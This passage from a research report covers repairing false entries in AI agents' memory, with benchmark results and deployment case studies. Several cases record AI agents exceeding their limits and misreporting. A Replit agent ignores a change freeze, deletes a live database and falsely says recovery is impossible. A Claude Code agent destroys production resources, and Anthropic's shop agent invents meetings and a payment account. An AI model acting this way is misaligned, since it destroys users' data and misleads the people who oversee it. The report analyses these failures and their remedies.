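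*AgentDebugX*, a 2026 toolkit by Zhu, Ye and colleagues, allows a cleaner comparison because its results are reported as numbers of tasks. A model found the root cause of each failure, and the agent then retried the task once. This repaired 13 of 73 failed GAIA tasks (18%), while three self-correction methods repaired between 4 and 6. Accuracy on the whole set rose from 55.8% to 63.6%. *AgentDebugX and the Closed-Loop Debugging Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the agent ran on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and that the three other methods were Reflexion, CRITIC and AutoManual. Those methods also give the agent some kind of feedback, so finding the cause seems to help beyond allowing a second attempt. However, the lead is only seven to nine tasks, and luck could account for part of it.

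Other results also suggest that diagnosis helps, but they are weaker evidence of how much. *AgentDebug*, the toolkit's predecessor, reports that feedback on the root cause raised task success by a relative 26% across GAIA, WebShop and ALFWorld, which would take a success rate from 40% to about 50%. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) passed diagnoses from a small trained model to existing multi-agent systems and reported gains of 4.8% to 14.2%.

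*Aegis* (2025), which analysed 142 failed runs, suggests why a targeted correction can work. Models often performed a failed operation correctly when researchers gave it to them in isolation. The refund agent can probably read a returns policy correctly once it is given the policy.

### Removing only what rests on the false entry

Restoring the last clean version of the memory would remove the 90-day line, but also every true entry the agent has written since. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, propose a more selective method, which they call dependency-guided rollback repair. It starts once somebody has identified the false entries:

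1. The software builds a graph, or network of links, from the provenance the agent recorded as it worked. Each link runs from a piece of evidence to the claim, plan, action, answer or memory entry that used it.
2. It follows the links forward from the false entry to everything that may depend on it. An item that merely came later isn't included.
3. It checks whether each of these items also has independent support, meaning evidence that doesn't trace back to the false entry.
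4. It deletes the false entry, quarantines unsupported entries that repeat a detail from it, and marks unsupported claims and plans as invalid.
5. It reruns the invalid steps that could affect the final answer, and has the agent answer again.

The table shows the refund agent's memory from the false entry onwards, with two more entries that the agent wrote later. The last column gives the result of applying the published rules.

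| Entry | What the agent based it on | Restoring version 2 | Selective repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. The return window is 90 days | Its own invention | Removed | Deleted |
| 4. The shop has refunded £40 for order 48213 | The 90-day line and the order record | Removed | Kept |
| 5. The customer on account 8832 has moved to Leeds | The customer's message | Removed | Kept |
| 6. Accept returns up to 90 days after purchase | An overnight summary of entry 3 | Removed | Quarantined |
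| 7. A 75-day-old purchase qualified for a refund | The 90-day line and the order record | Removed | Kept, wrongly |

Entry 5 has no link to the false line. Entry 4 is linked to it because the agent consulted the line before paying, but the agent also looked up the order, and the order record doesn't depend on the line. Keeping entry 4 helps prevent a second payment. Entry 6 depends only on the false line, so the software hides it from the agent and keeps it for auditors.

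Entry 7 shows a weakness in the rules, which keep an entry if one piece of sound evidence supports even part of it. The agent read the true purchase date from the order record, so the rules could preserve its decision to approve the 75-day refund, the decision the shop most wants to reverse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this leniency. In their example, the software keeps a travel plan that sets a destination and a budget, even if the sound source covers only the destination.

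An operator can switch off the check for independent support. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this raised the share of correct answers after repair from 85.3% to 88.0% and lowered the share of sound entries kept from 100% to 98.6%. A shop that pays out money could reasonably accept that trade-off. The software would then rerun the 75-day decision, but entry 7 would still stay in memory. The quarantine rule looks for details copied from the false entry, and entry 7 doesn't contain the number 90.

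An invented fact usually appears in the agent's reasoning before it reaches memory, but the method accepts only memory entries as faults. If the log includes the session in which the agent invented the window, the software will rerun the step that saved the line but keep the earlier thought that the window is 90 days. The agent could then save the same line again. To prevent this, the reviewer would have to mark the thought as false too, or give the agent the policy before the rerun.

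Neither the repair nor a full rollback recovers the money. Rerunning a step that pays a refund could also pay it twice, unless the payment tool has a test mode or a way to reverse the transaction.

### Results on 150 planted failures

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. They planted four kinds of fault: a corrupted value, an outdated entry that should have been deleted, an entry about another user, and an inaccurate summary. They kept a case only if the fault changed the agent's final answer and affected at least one later item.

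One of the customer support cases closely resembles the refund example. The agent had correctly stored a 30-day refund window, but a later update of the summary changed it to 45 days. The software found 21 items that might depend on the bad summary. It deleted the summary, reran the update and the steps leading to the answer, and kept four other entries that had independent support. The agent then correctly answered 30 days.

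The table compares the method with several alternatives, all using GPT-4o. In "model as judge", a language model reads the failure and writes its own repair plan. The log-tracing method repairs the steps in the log but not the memory.

| Method | Correct answer after repair (%) | Error returned later (%) | Sound entries kept (%) | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the memory | 40.7 | 19.7 | 0 | 4.0 |
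| Delete the entries the agent retrieved | 34.0 | 43.1 | 78.9 | 4.1 |
| Log tracing | 60.7 | 34.1 | 99.7 | 4.7 |
| Model as judge | 77.3 | 12.1 | 100 | 9.8 |
| Selective repair | 85.3 | 26.6 | 100 | 5.7 |
| Selective repair, but rerunning every step | 84.0 | 7.1 | 100 | 24.0 |

Selective repair produced the most correct answers and used 41.8% fewer model calls than the judge. Emptying the memory worked poorly because the agent often needed the correct entries to answer.

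The software received a list of the false entries, so the 85.3% does not measure how often an operator would find them in practice. The experiment also barely tested the quarantine step. Of 143 entries that might have depended on a false one, 141 passed the check for independent support, and the software quarantined none. The results therefore mainly measure the effect of deleting known false entries and rerunning the right steps.

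Selective repair recovered 68.0% of 50 tasks adapted from LongMemEval-V2, a separate benchmark, compared with 54.0% for log tracing and 26.0% for the judge. Most of these tasks had two to four false entries. The judge's poor score suggests that a model has trouble planning a repair when several entries repeat the same falsehood. In one task, the agent had to name a button on a web page, and three memory entries gave the same wrong label. The judge's plan deleted all three, but the agent still repeated the wrong label. Selective repair looked up the page again and found the correct one.

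### Why the error comes back

Wang and colleagues measured recurrence by loading the repaired memory into a fresh agent and asking the last question again. They counted an error as recurring if the false detail reappeared or a necessary fact was missing. They tested only the cases that the method had repaired, so the recurrence rate has to be combined with the success rate. With selective repair, the answer was corrected and the error did not return in about 63% of all 150 cases. The figure was about 68% for the judge and 78% for rerunning every step. These figures matter more than the 85.3% for a shop that will use the same memory with the next customer.

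Most recurrences involved outdated entries. The published rates imply 34 recurrences in total, 25 of them among the 32 repaired cases with an outdated entry. These cases probably failed again because the planted fault had also removed the newer entry that should have replaced the old one, so deleting the old entry left the fresh agent with nothing to answer from. None of the repaired cases with a corrupted value failed again.

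The refund agent faces the same risk if the shop deletes the 90-day line and stores nothing in its place. Its memory will again contain nothing about the returns window, as it did before the agent invented the figure. An entry such as "Check the returns policy for the current window" would fill the gap without becoming outdated.

Recurrence was lower with newer models. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, selective repair and the judge repaired almost the same share of cases (73.3% and 74.0%), and errors returned in 9.1% and 10.8% of them. With Qwen3.6-27B, selective repair fixed more cases than the judge (66.0% against 61.3%) and had lower recurrence (6.1% against 19.6%). The high recurrence with GPT-4o may therefore be due as much to that model as to the method. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

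### Withdrawing everything first

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. When an entry turns out to be false, the software immediately withdraws everything the agent built from it, even items that have other support. The software then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources and tests each rebuilt item. An item returns to use only if it passes and any withdrawn items it relies on have been rebuilt too.

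In the refund example, entries 4, 6 and 7 would disappear from the agent's view at once. This deals with the 75-day note, which would fail a check against the real policy. But the record of the £40 refund would also disappear until the software had rebuilt it, so the refund tool would have to check the shop's ledger in the meantime.

Rebuilding takes model calls, and some items aren't worth the effort. The software gives each item a value and a cost, and chooses the set with the highest total of

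value − λ × cost

where λ sets how much cost matters. Zhao and colleagues used 0.3. Suppose a summary of the shop's rules has a value of 1 and a cost of 5, so its score is −0.5 and it isn't worth rebuilding for its own sake. If a checklist with a value of 3 and a cost of 2 depends on the summary, the checklist scores 2.4 and the pair scores 1.9, so the software rebuilds both. It can find the best set exactly, because the problem is equivalent to a standard one in network theory.

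The researchers compared this method with six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep. After a source had been deleted, corrected or replaced, these systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent. Zhao and colleagues' method left none, because it withdraws them all. The more informative result is that the software restored only 5% to 45% of the items it considered for rebuilding, depending on the benchmark and the kind of change. Attempting every possible repair would have restored only slightly more and used more resources.

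How rebuilt items were tested also mattered. Checking only an item's format let through 88.6% of the items that should have failed, checking only its performance on tasks let through 29.8%, and checking both let through none. However, the study's overall task score doesn't show whether agents made fewer mistakes, because it is calculated from how many of the items a task used were missing or outdated.

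### When the provenance has gaps

Both methods can find only the items that the provenance links to the false entry. Zhao and colleagues measured what happens when some links are missing:

| Links missing (%) | Affected items still available to the agent (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 17.7 |
| 2 | 34.2 |
| 5 | 61.8 |

A small loss does so much damage probably because one missing link can hide a whole chain of entries. If the log doesn't show that entry 6 came from entry 3, the software will miss entry 6 and everything the agent based on it.

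Real provenance is likely to have larger gaps than these. In Wang and colleagues' system, the model itself lists the evidence it used at each step. Models are unreliable at this, as Liu and Zhao found when they checked the citations in memory entries. A bad citation would mislead the software in a similar way to a missing link.

It would be safer for the software around the model to log every memory entry it places in the model's input, whether or not the model cites it. This would link some items to entries that had no influence on them, so the repair would withdraw more than necessary. When a false policy leads to payments, withdrawing too much is a smaller mistake than withdrawing too little.

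### Lessons for later tasks

Cleaning the memory removes one false fact, but the agent may still invent others. One way to prevent this is to have the agent learn from its reviewed failures. Reflexion, a method that Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, popularised this idea. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying the same task again. This can improve the second attempt, but a shop mostly needs the lesson to help with other customers.

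Vo, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair*, tested whether remembering past corrections and failures helps an agent on later tasks. Their agent used the small model Qwen2.5-7B to translate questions into database queries. It stored corrections verified against the right answer, along with failed attempts, and consulted them on later questions. An agent that repaired its queries but remembered nothing was 66.3% accurate on the Spider benchmark and 47.4% on BIRD, a harder one. With memory, accuracy rose to 69.8% and 48.4%, which removed about one in ten of the remaining errors on Spider and one in fifty on BIRD.

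Reflexion-style notes did better on BIRD, at 51.2%, but used much more computation. Vo and colleagues also found that the stored failures added little, and that experience with the same database helped most consistently. By analogy, a refund agent would probably learn more from past mistakes with its own shop's policies than from general advice to be careful. But a shop can seldom check its corrections against a known right answer, so its gain will probably be smaller.

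The way the lessons reach the agent also matters. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) keep them outside the model's input. When their software detects a failure, it retrieves the matching lessons and uses them to guide the agent's recovery. It then checks, without access to the task's score, whether the agent has recovered, and stores a new lesson only if it has. The lessons helped on tasks the agent hadn't seen. When the researchers showed the agent the whole collection, its performance fell, even though it could still look up the relevant lessons when needed.

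### When the lesson is wrong

A correct lesson can cause errors when the agent applies it to the wrong case. The rule "Refuse returns after 30 days" would have stopped the bad refunds, but it would mislead the agent if the shop gives customers longer to return faulty goods. Ji and colleagues found that lessons about failures work badly when the failure they describe isn't present, and that removing those lessons from the agent's notes improved its performance.

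There is less direct evidence on false lessons. The closest evidence is that Xiong and colleagues' driving agent did worse when its stored examples contained errors. A false lesson could plausibly do more damage than a bad example, because it is an instruction that may apply to many more tasks.

If agents saved every diagnosis, they would often store false lessons, since even the best methods find the right step in only about half of failures. In one of Ma and colleagues' cases, the agents had to find a train's arrival time. The model's diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, but that agent had already opened the file. The task failed again after the agent was told to open it.

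Sometimes the agent wasn't at fault. Hu, Shukla and Huang, in *Verifying the Verifiers*, warn that some failures on coding benchmarks come from ambiguous instructions or broken tests, and that training a model on them as though they were its own errors corrupts what it learns. The same could happen with stored lessons. If a refund failed because the payment system was down, the agent might wrongly record that the order number was invalid.

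Requiring a successful rerun before storing a lesson filters out some false lessons, but an agent can also succeed by luck. If 20% of reruns succeed without a lesson, a useless lesson would pass a single rerun 20% of the time. If the shop required at least two successes in three reruns, as Ma and colleagues did to confirm a diagnosis, that chance would fall to 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. The shop could do better by comparing reruns with and without the lesson, and by including some tasks where the lesson shouldn't apply.

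A lesson stays valid longer if it tells the agent where to look up a fact instead of stating the fact. "The return window is 30 days" becomes false when the policy changes, but "Open the returns policy before stating a return window" still applies. The agent can ignore either lesson, so stored lessons are most useful where the refund tool can't check the facts itself, as with the customer who bought two kettles.

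## What have real deployments shown?

In the best-documented cases, the right information usually existed when the agent went wrong, but the agent couldn't reach it, didn't look it up or misread it. Operators mostly responded by restricting what the agent could change and by making it check facts before acting. Their accounts reasonably support these changes, but only Anthropic's shop experiment has before-and-after figures, and Anthropic changed so much at once that nobody can tell how much each remedy contributed.

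### A correct page and a wrong answer

Moffatt v. Air Canada, decided in 2024, concerned a customer service chatbot that answered questions but took no actions. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It said customers could travel first and claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the same site with the actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt took the company to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

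Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read the correct rule on the linked page. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the company's website was accurate and another wasn't. Linking to the correct rule was therefore no defence when the chatbot contradicted it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't establish whether it made up the 90-day rule or took it from an old document.

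### Replit's deleted database

Replit lets people build apps by describing them to an AI agent, which writes and runs the code. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, had been building an app there for nine days when the agent deleted its live database. He had ordered a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's own account, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

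The agent's database queries had come back empty. According to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), which reproduces the posts of both sides, the agent then ran "npm run db:push" without asking. A command with that name usually changes a database's structure to match the code, which can destroy data.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases and that the agent had destroyed every earlier version. This error could have done more lasting damage than the previous one, but Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. He later told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's report instead of relying on it.

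Replit already had the relevant remedy, versioning. In May 2025, two months before the deletion, Replit (2025) had announced previews of earlier checkpoints and a "time travel" feature. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, says it keeps a history of all data changes, typically for up to seven days. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback reverses database changes. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent hadn't had access to the proper internal documentation. So versioning worked, but the agent answered a question about Replit's own product without grounding its answer in a source, and the user nearly gave up on a working backup.

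Not every detail of the story is equally secure. The table compares Lemkin's and SaaStr's accounts with Masad's posts, as the press quoted them.

| Detail | Lemkin and SaaStr | Masad |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Reported it | Confirmed it |
| The agent ignored a freeze | Reported it | Acknowledged the complaint and promised a planning mode |
| The database held 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | Gave the same figures as the agent | Gave no figures |
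| The agent said that recovery was impossible | Reported it | Said the agent lacked the right documentation |
| A rollback restored the data | Reported it | Said Replit had backups and a one-click restore |
| The agent invented 4,000 users | Not in SaaStr's written account | Didn't address it |

LatestLY reports both the invented users and false test results. The headline of The Register's article, archived in the AI Incident Database as *Report 5578*, also mentions faked data. This part of the story is plausible but has less support than the deletion or the false claim about recovery.

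The cause of the deletion is also unclear. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent as saying it "panicked instead of thinking", and many reports repeated the word "panicked". But the agent wrote that explanation afterwards, in reply to an angry user, so it is weak evidence of the cause. Neither side explains why the queries came back empty. If the agent took an empty result to mean that the database held nothing worth keeping, that inference led to the deletion.

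### What Replit changed

Before the deletion, Replit apps used one database for both development and live customer data, as the company acknowledged in an announcement collected by PulseAugur. SaaStr hadn't realised this. Replit then began to separate the two and to keep the agent in the development copy by default. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent accesses live data only through a read-only copy.

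Of the changes, this one most clearly addresses the deletion, because it doesn't depend on the agent being right. An agent that misidentifies the live database as empty still can't write to it through a read-only copy. The documentation describes databases that Replit manages, so an app connected to an outside database may not have the same protection.

Replit also required the agent to search the company's documentation, which is directly relevant to the agent's false statement about recovery. SaaStr says the agent will "presumably" describe the recovery options correctly from now on, but Replit hasn't published a test. A user who has lost data would do better to open the recovery menu than to ask the agent whether recovery is possible.

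Separating the databases also made recovery slightly more complicated. In July 2025, rolling back the development environment restored Lemkin's live data, probably because the development and live data were in the same database. Replit now lets users return the development database to a checkpoint, if they select "Database" among the additional options, and uses a separate procedure to restore the live database to a chosen moment. A user in a hurry could restore the code and leave the data as it was. In *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, Replit promises that "you never have to worry about losing your work", but gives no figures on how often restores succeed.

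The planning mode lets a user discuss changes with the agent but prevents the agent from making them. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted that it was a true freeze. If that doubt is right, a user who wants an agent to stop changing things should remove its permission to change them, because eleven instructions didn't stop it.

### A misread record in 2026

In early 2026 another agent deleted a live database, this time after working from an accurate record. Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, whose courses have reached more than 100,000 people. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the website of a different project, AI Shipping Labs. His post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes a cautious plan to move that site to Amazon's cloud in stages and switch the main web address only after everything worked.

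The agent managed the cloud resources with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, networks and databases according to a written description. Terraform keeps a state file that records which real resources match the description. If the file is missing, Terraform treats those resources as not yet created and will build them again. Its "destroy" command deletes everything the state file lists.

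Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Claude was supposed to remove only duplicates. Tom's Hardware reports that once Claude had the state file, it ran "destroy" to set things up properly afterwards. The state file also described DataTalks.Club, so the command wiped both sites, including a database with two and a half years of records.

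Claude doesn't seem to have invented anything here. The state file was a system of record, and it correctly listed the live database. A lookup to confirm that the database existed would have passed, just as the refund agent's lookup passes when it finds another customer's order. The software would have had to check something else, such as whether people were still using the database or whether its owner had marked it as live.

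The command also deleted the database snapshots that Grigorev was relying on as backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data within about a day. Versioning helped only because Amazon could still recover data that no longer appeared in Grigorev's account. An operator who stores old versions of an agent's memory where the agent can delete them takes the same risk.

*Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev published by Rootly, which sells incident-response software, attributes the loss to a chain of small decisions that each sounded reasonable, so it is hard to single out one as decisive. If the state file had been in place from the start, there might have been no duplicates to clear up. If the two sites had had separate descriptions, "destroy" would have left the courses intact. If there had been backups elsewhere, the deletion would have been only a nuisance. Grigorev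 could fix each of these problems without deciding which one caused the loss.

Grigorev has since added protection against deletion and a periodic test of whether the database can be restored. The test is the more unusual measure, but it would have exposed a backup that disappears along with the original database only if it had included deleting that database. Deletion protection makes Amazon's software reject the delete command until someone switches the protection off. An agent with full permissions could do that, so it is safest if only a person can. Grigorev now pays 10% more for Amazon's cloud as a result of the episode, according to the title of the post-mortem.

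### The shopkeeper that invented a meeting

Anthropic's shop experiment is closer to the refund agent than either deletion, because its agent dealt with customers for weeks and relied on its own notes. The company's report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack, the office messaging service. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, restocked the fridge. The full history was too long for the model's input, so Claudius had tools for saving notes, such as cash balances, and reading them later.

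Claudius, the AI agent in Anthropic's experiment, lost money. For a time it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. An employee asked why it gave an employee discount when nearly all its customers were employees. It announced that it would drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic counts learning and memory among the experiment's substantial problems.

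On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. After a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for another supplier and claimed to have signed the contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the family in The Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

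At the end of the episode, Claudius invented another event, recording in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius learned there that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. It repeated this explanation to staff and then went back to normal work. Someone who read only its messages to customers would have seen the problem disappear, but its notes now contained a false account of the cause.

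Staff could easily refute these claims because they knew who worked at Andon Labs and whether a meeting had happened, but Anthropic says it doesn't understand what set off the confusion or how Claudius recovered. One possible contributor is that Claudius had been told it was using email when it was really using Slack.

### Better records, newer models and a manager

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a more successful shop. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Claudius became reliable at finding products and setting sensible prices for customers who dealt with it in good faith. The table lists problems from the first phase alongside the changes that most directly addressed them.

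| Problem in the first phase | Change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Sold items below cost | Claudius always sees what it paid, and researches a product before quoting a price | Higher, more realistic prices |
| Promised delivery too soon | Claudius checks delivery times before answering | Longer, more realistic waits |
| Gave discounts and free items too readily | A second agent acts as manager, with stricter prompts for both | Discounts down about 80%, free items halved |
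| Sent customers to an invented account | Claudius can create payment links | No figure |
| Kept poor track of customers and orders | Customer database and reminders | No separate figure |

Anthropic considers the compulsory procedures among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before replying. This grounded its answer before it made a promise, and Anthropic compares the procedure to the checklists organisations use to remember past mistakes. The payment links may have helped in a similar way, since Claudius is less likely to invent an account number when a tool supplies the link, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the problem came back.

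The manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, looks successful only when judged by the figures for discounts and free items. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many, or over 800. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each lost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount lost only part of it. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have made money in spite of its manager.

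Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Similarly, if an operator has a second copy of a model check the first copy's memory entries or citations, both copies may accept the same false statement.

Too much else changed to credit the records and procedures with the improvement. Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and rewrote the instructions. It added a web browser, new locations and another agent that designed merchandise. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made tungsten cubes easier to sell at a profit. Customers grew tired of haggling. Anthropic also adjusted the system throughout and says there is no clean break between the phases.

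Neither report includes a count of invented facts, so even the remedies' combined effect on hallucination is unknown. Profit is a poor substitute for that count, because a shop can make money while its agent's notes describe meetings that never happened, or lose money by pricing real products badly.

Better records wouldn't have prevented some of the later failures. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee claimed that his whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this without evidence and, after a further suggestion, announced that a staff member called Mihir was the new chief executive. A customer database couldn't have exposed the false votes, because no one had recorded the real ones. The agent needed a rule to count only recorded votes. In another case, Claudius and Seymour were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later,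 until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. They could easily have found the law, but their procedures didn't require them to check for one.

### Why a quiet month proves little

Suppose a company's agents wrongly delete data once in every 10,000 runs. The company adds a safeguard and sees no deletions in the next 5,000 runs. There was a 61% chance of that result even if the safeguard did nothing (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). The company would need about 30,000 runs without a deletion to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below one in 10,000, if the runs are independent. None of the accounts of the two deletions gives the number of runs before or after the changes, so we can't use them to make even a rough estimate of this kind.

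The same gap makes it impossible to work out how often agents fail. Andon Labs has since run larger experiments, and Fortune (2026) describes shops and cafés in which a lead agent directs others that handle supplies and customers. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes two visitors who spent roughly two weeks trying to buy two mugs from one of these agents. The payment links failed, the instructions contradicted each other, and the mugs arrived broken. To tell how common such failures are, we would need to know how many other customers bought something without trouble.

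Some failures are also more likely to become public than others. A missing database is obvious within minutes, and Lemkin and Grigorev both had an audience to tell. A false line about returns in an agent's memory could lead it to approve refunds for months without anyone noticing, and a shop that found the error would have little reason to announce it. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent sudden, destructive errors relative to false memories. Project Vend has a different bias, because many of its customers were AI company staff who enjoyed trying to trick the agent. Its failures are better evidence of what a determined person can make an agent believe than of what happens in an ordinary week in a shop.

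Collections of incidents can add errors of their own. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) says that Grigorev lost the data and the backups, but its summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, doesn't mention that Amazon restored the data within about a day. Anyone counting permanent losses from such summaries would have to check each one against the operator's account.

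Before-and-after figures can also exaggerate the effect of a change, because operators usually make changes after an unusually bad period. The next period would probably have been better anyway. Rakuten's announcement gives no comparison group, so some of its claimed 97% fall in first-pass errors could have happened without the change.

Anthropic came close to a better test when it let Wall Street Journal reporters try both the first and second versions of the shop. That removed differences between offices, but the versions still differed in many ways, and Anthropic's report gives no scores. A company with hundreds of agents could do better by adding a single safeguard to a randomly chosen half and having people check the same number of decisions from each half, without knowing which half a decision came from.
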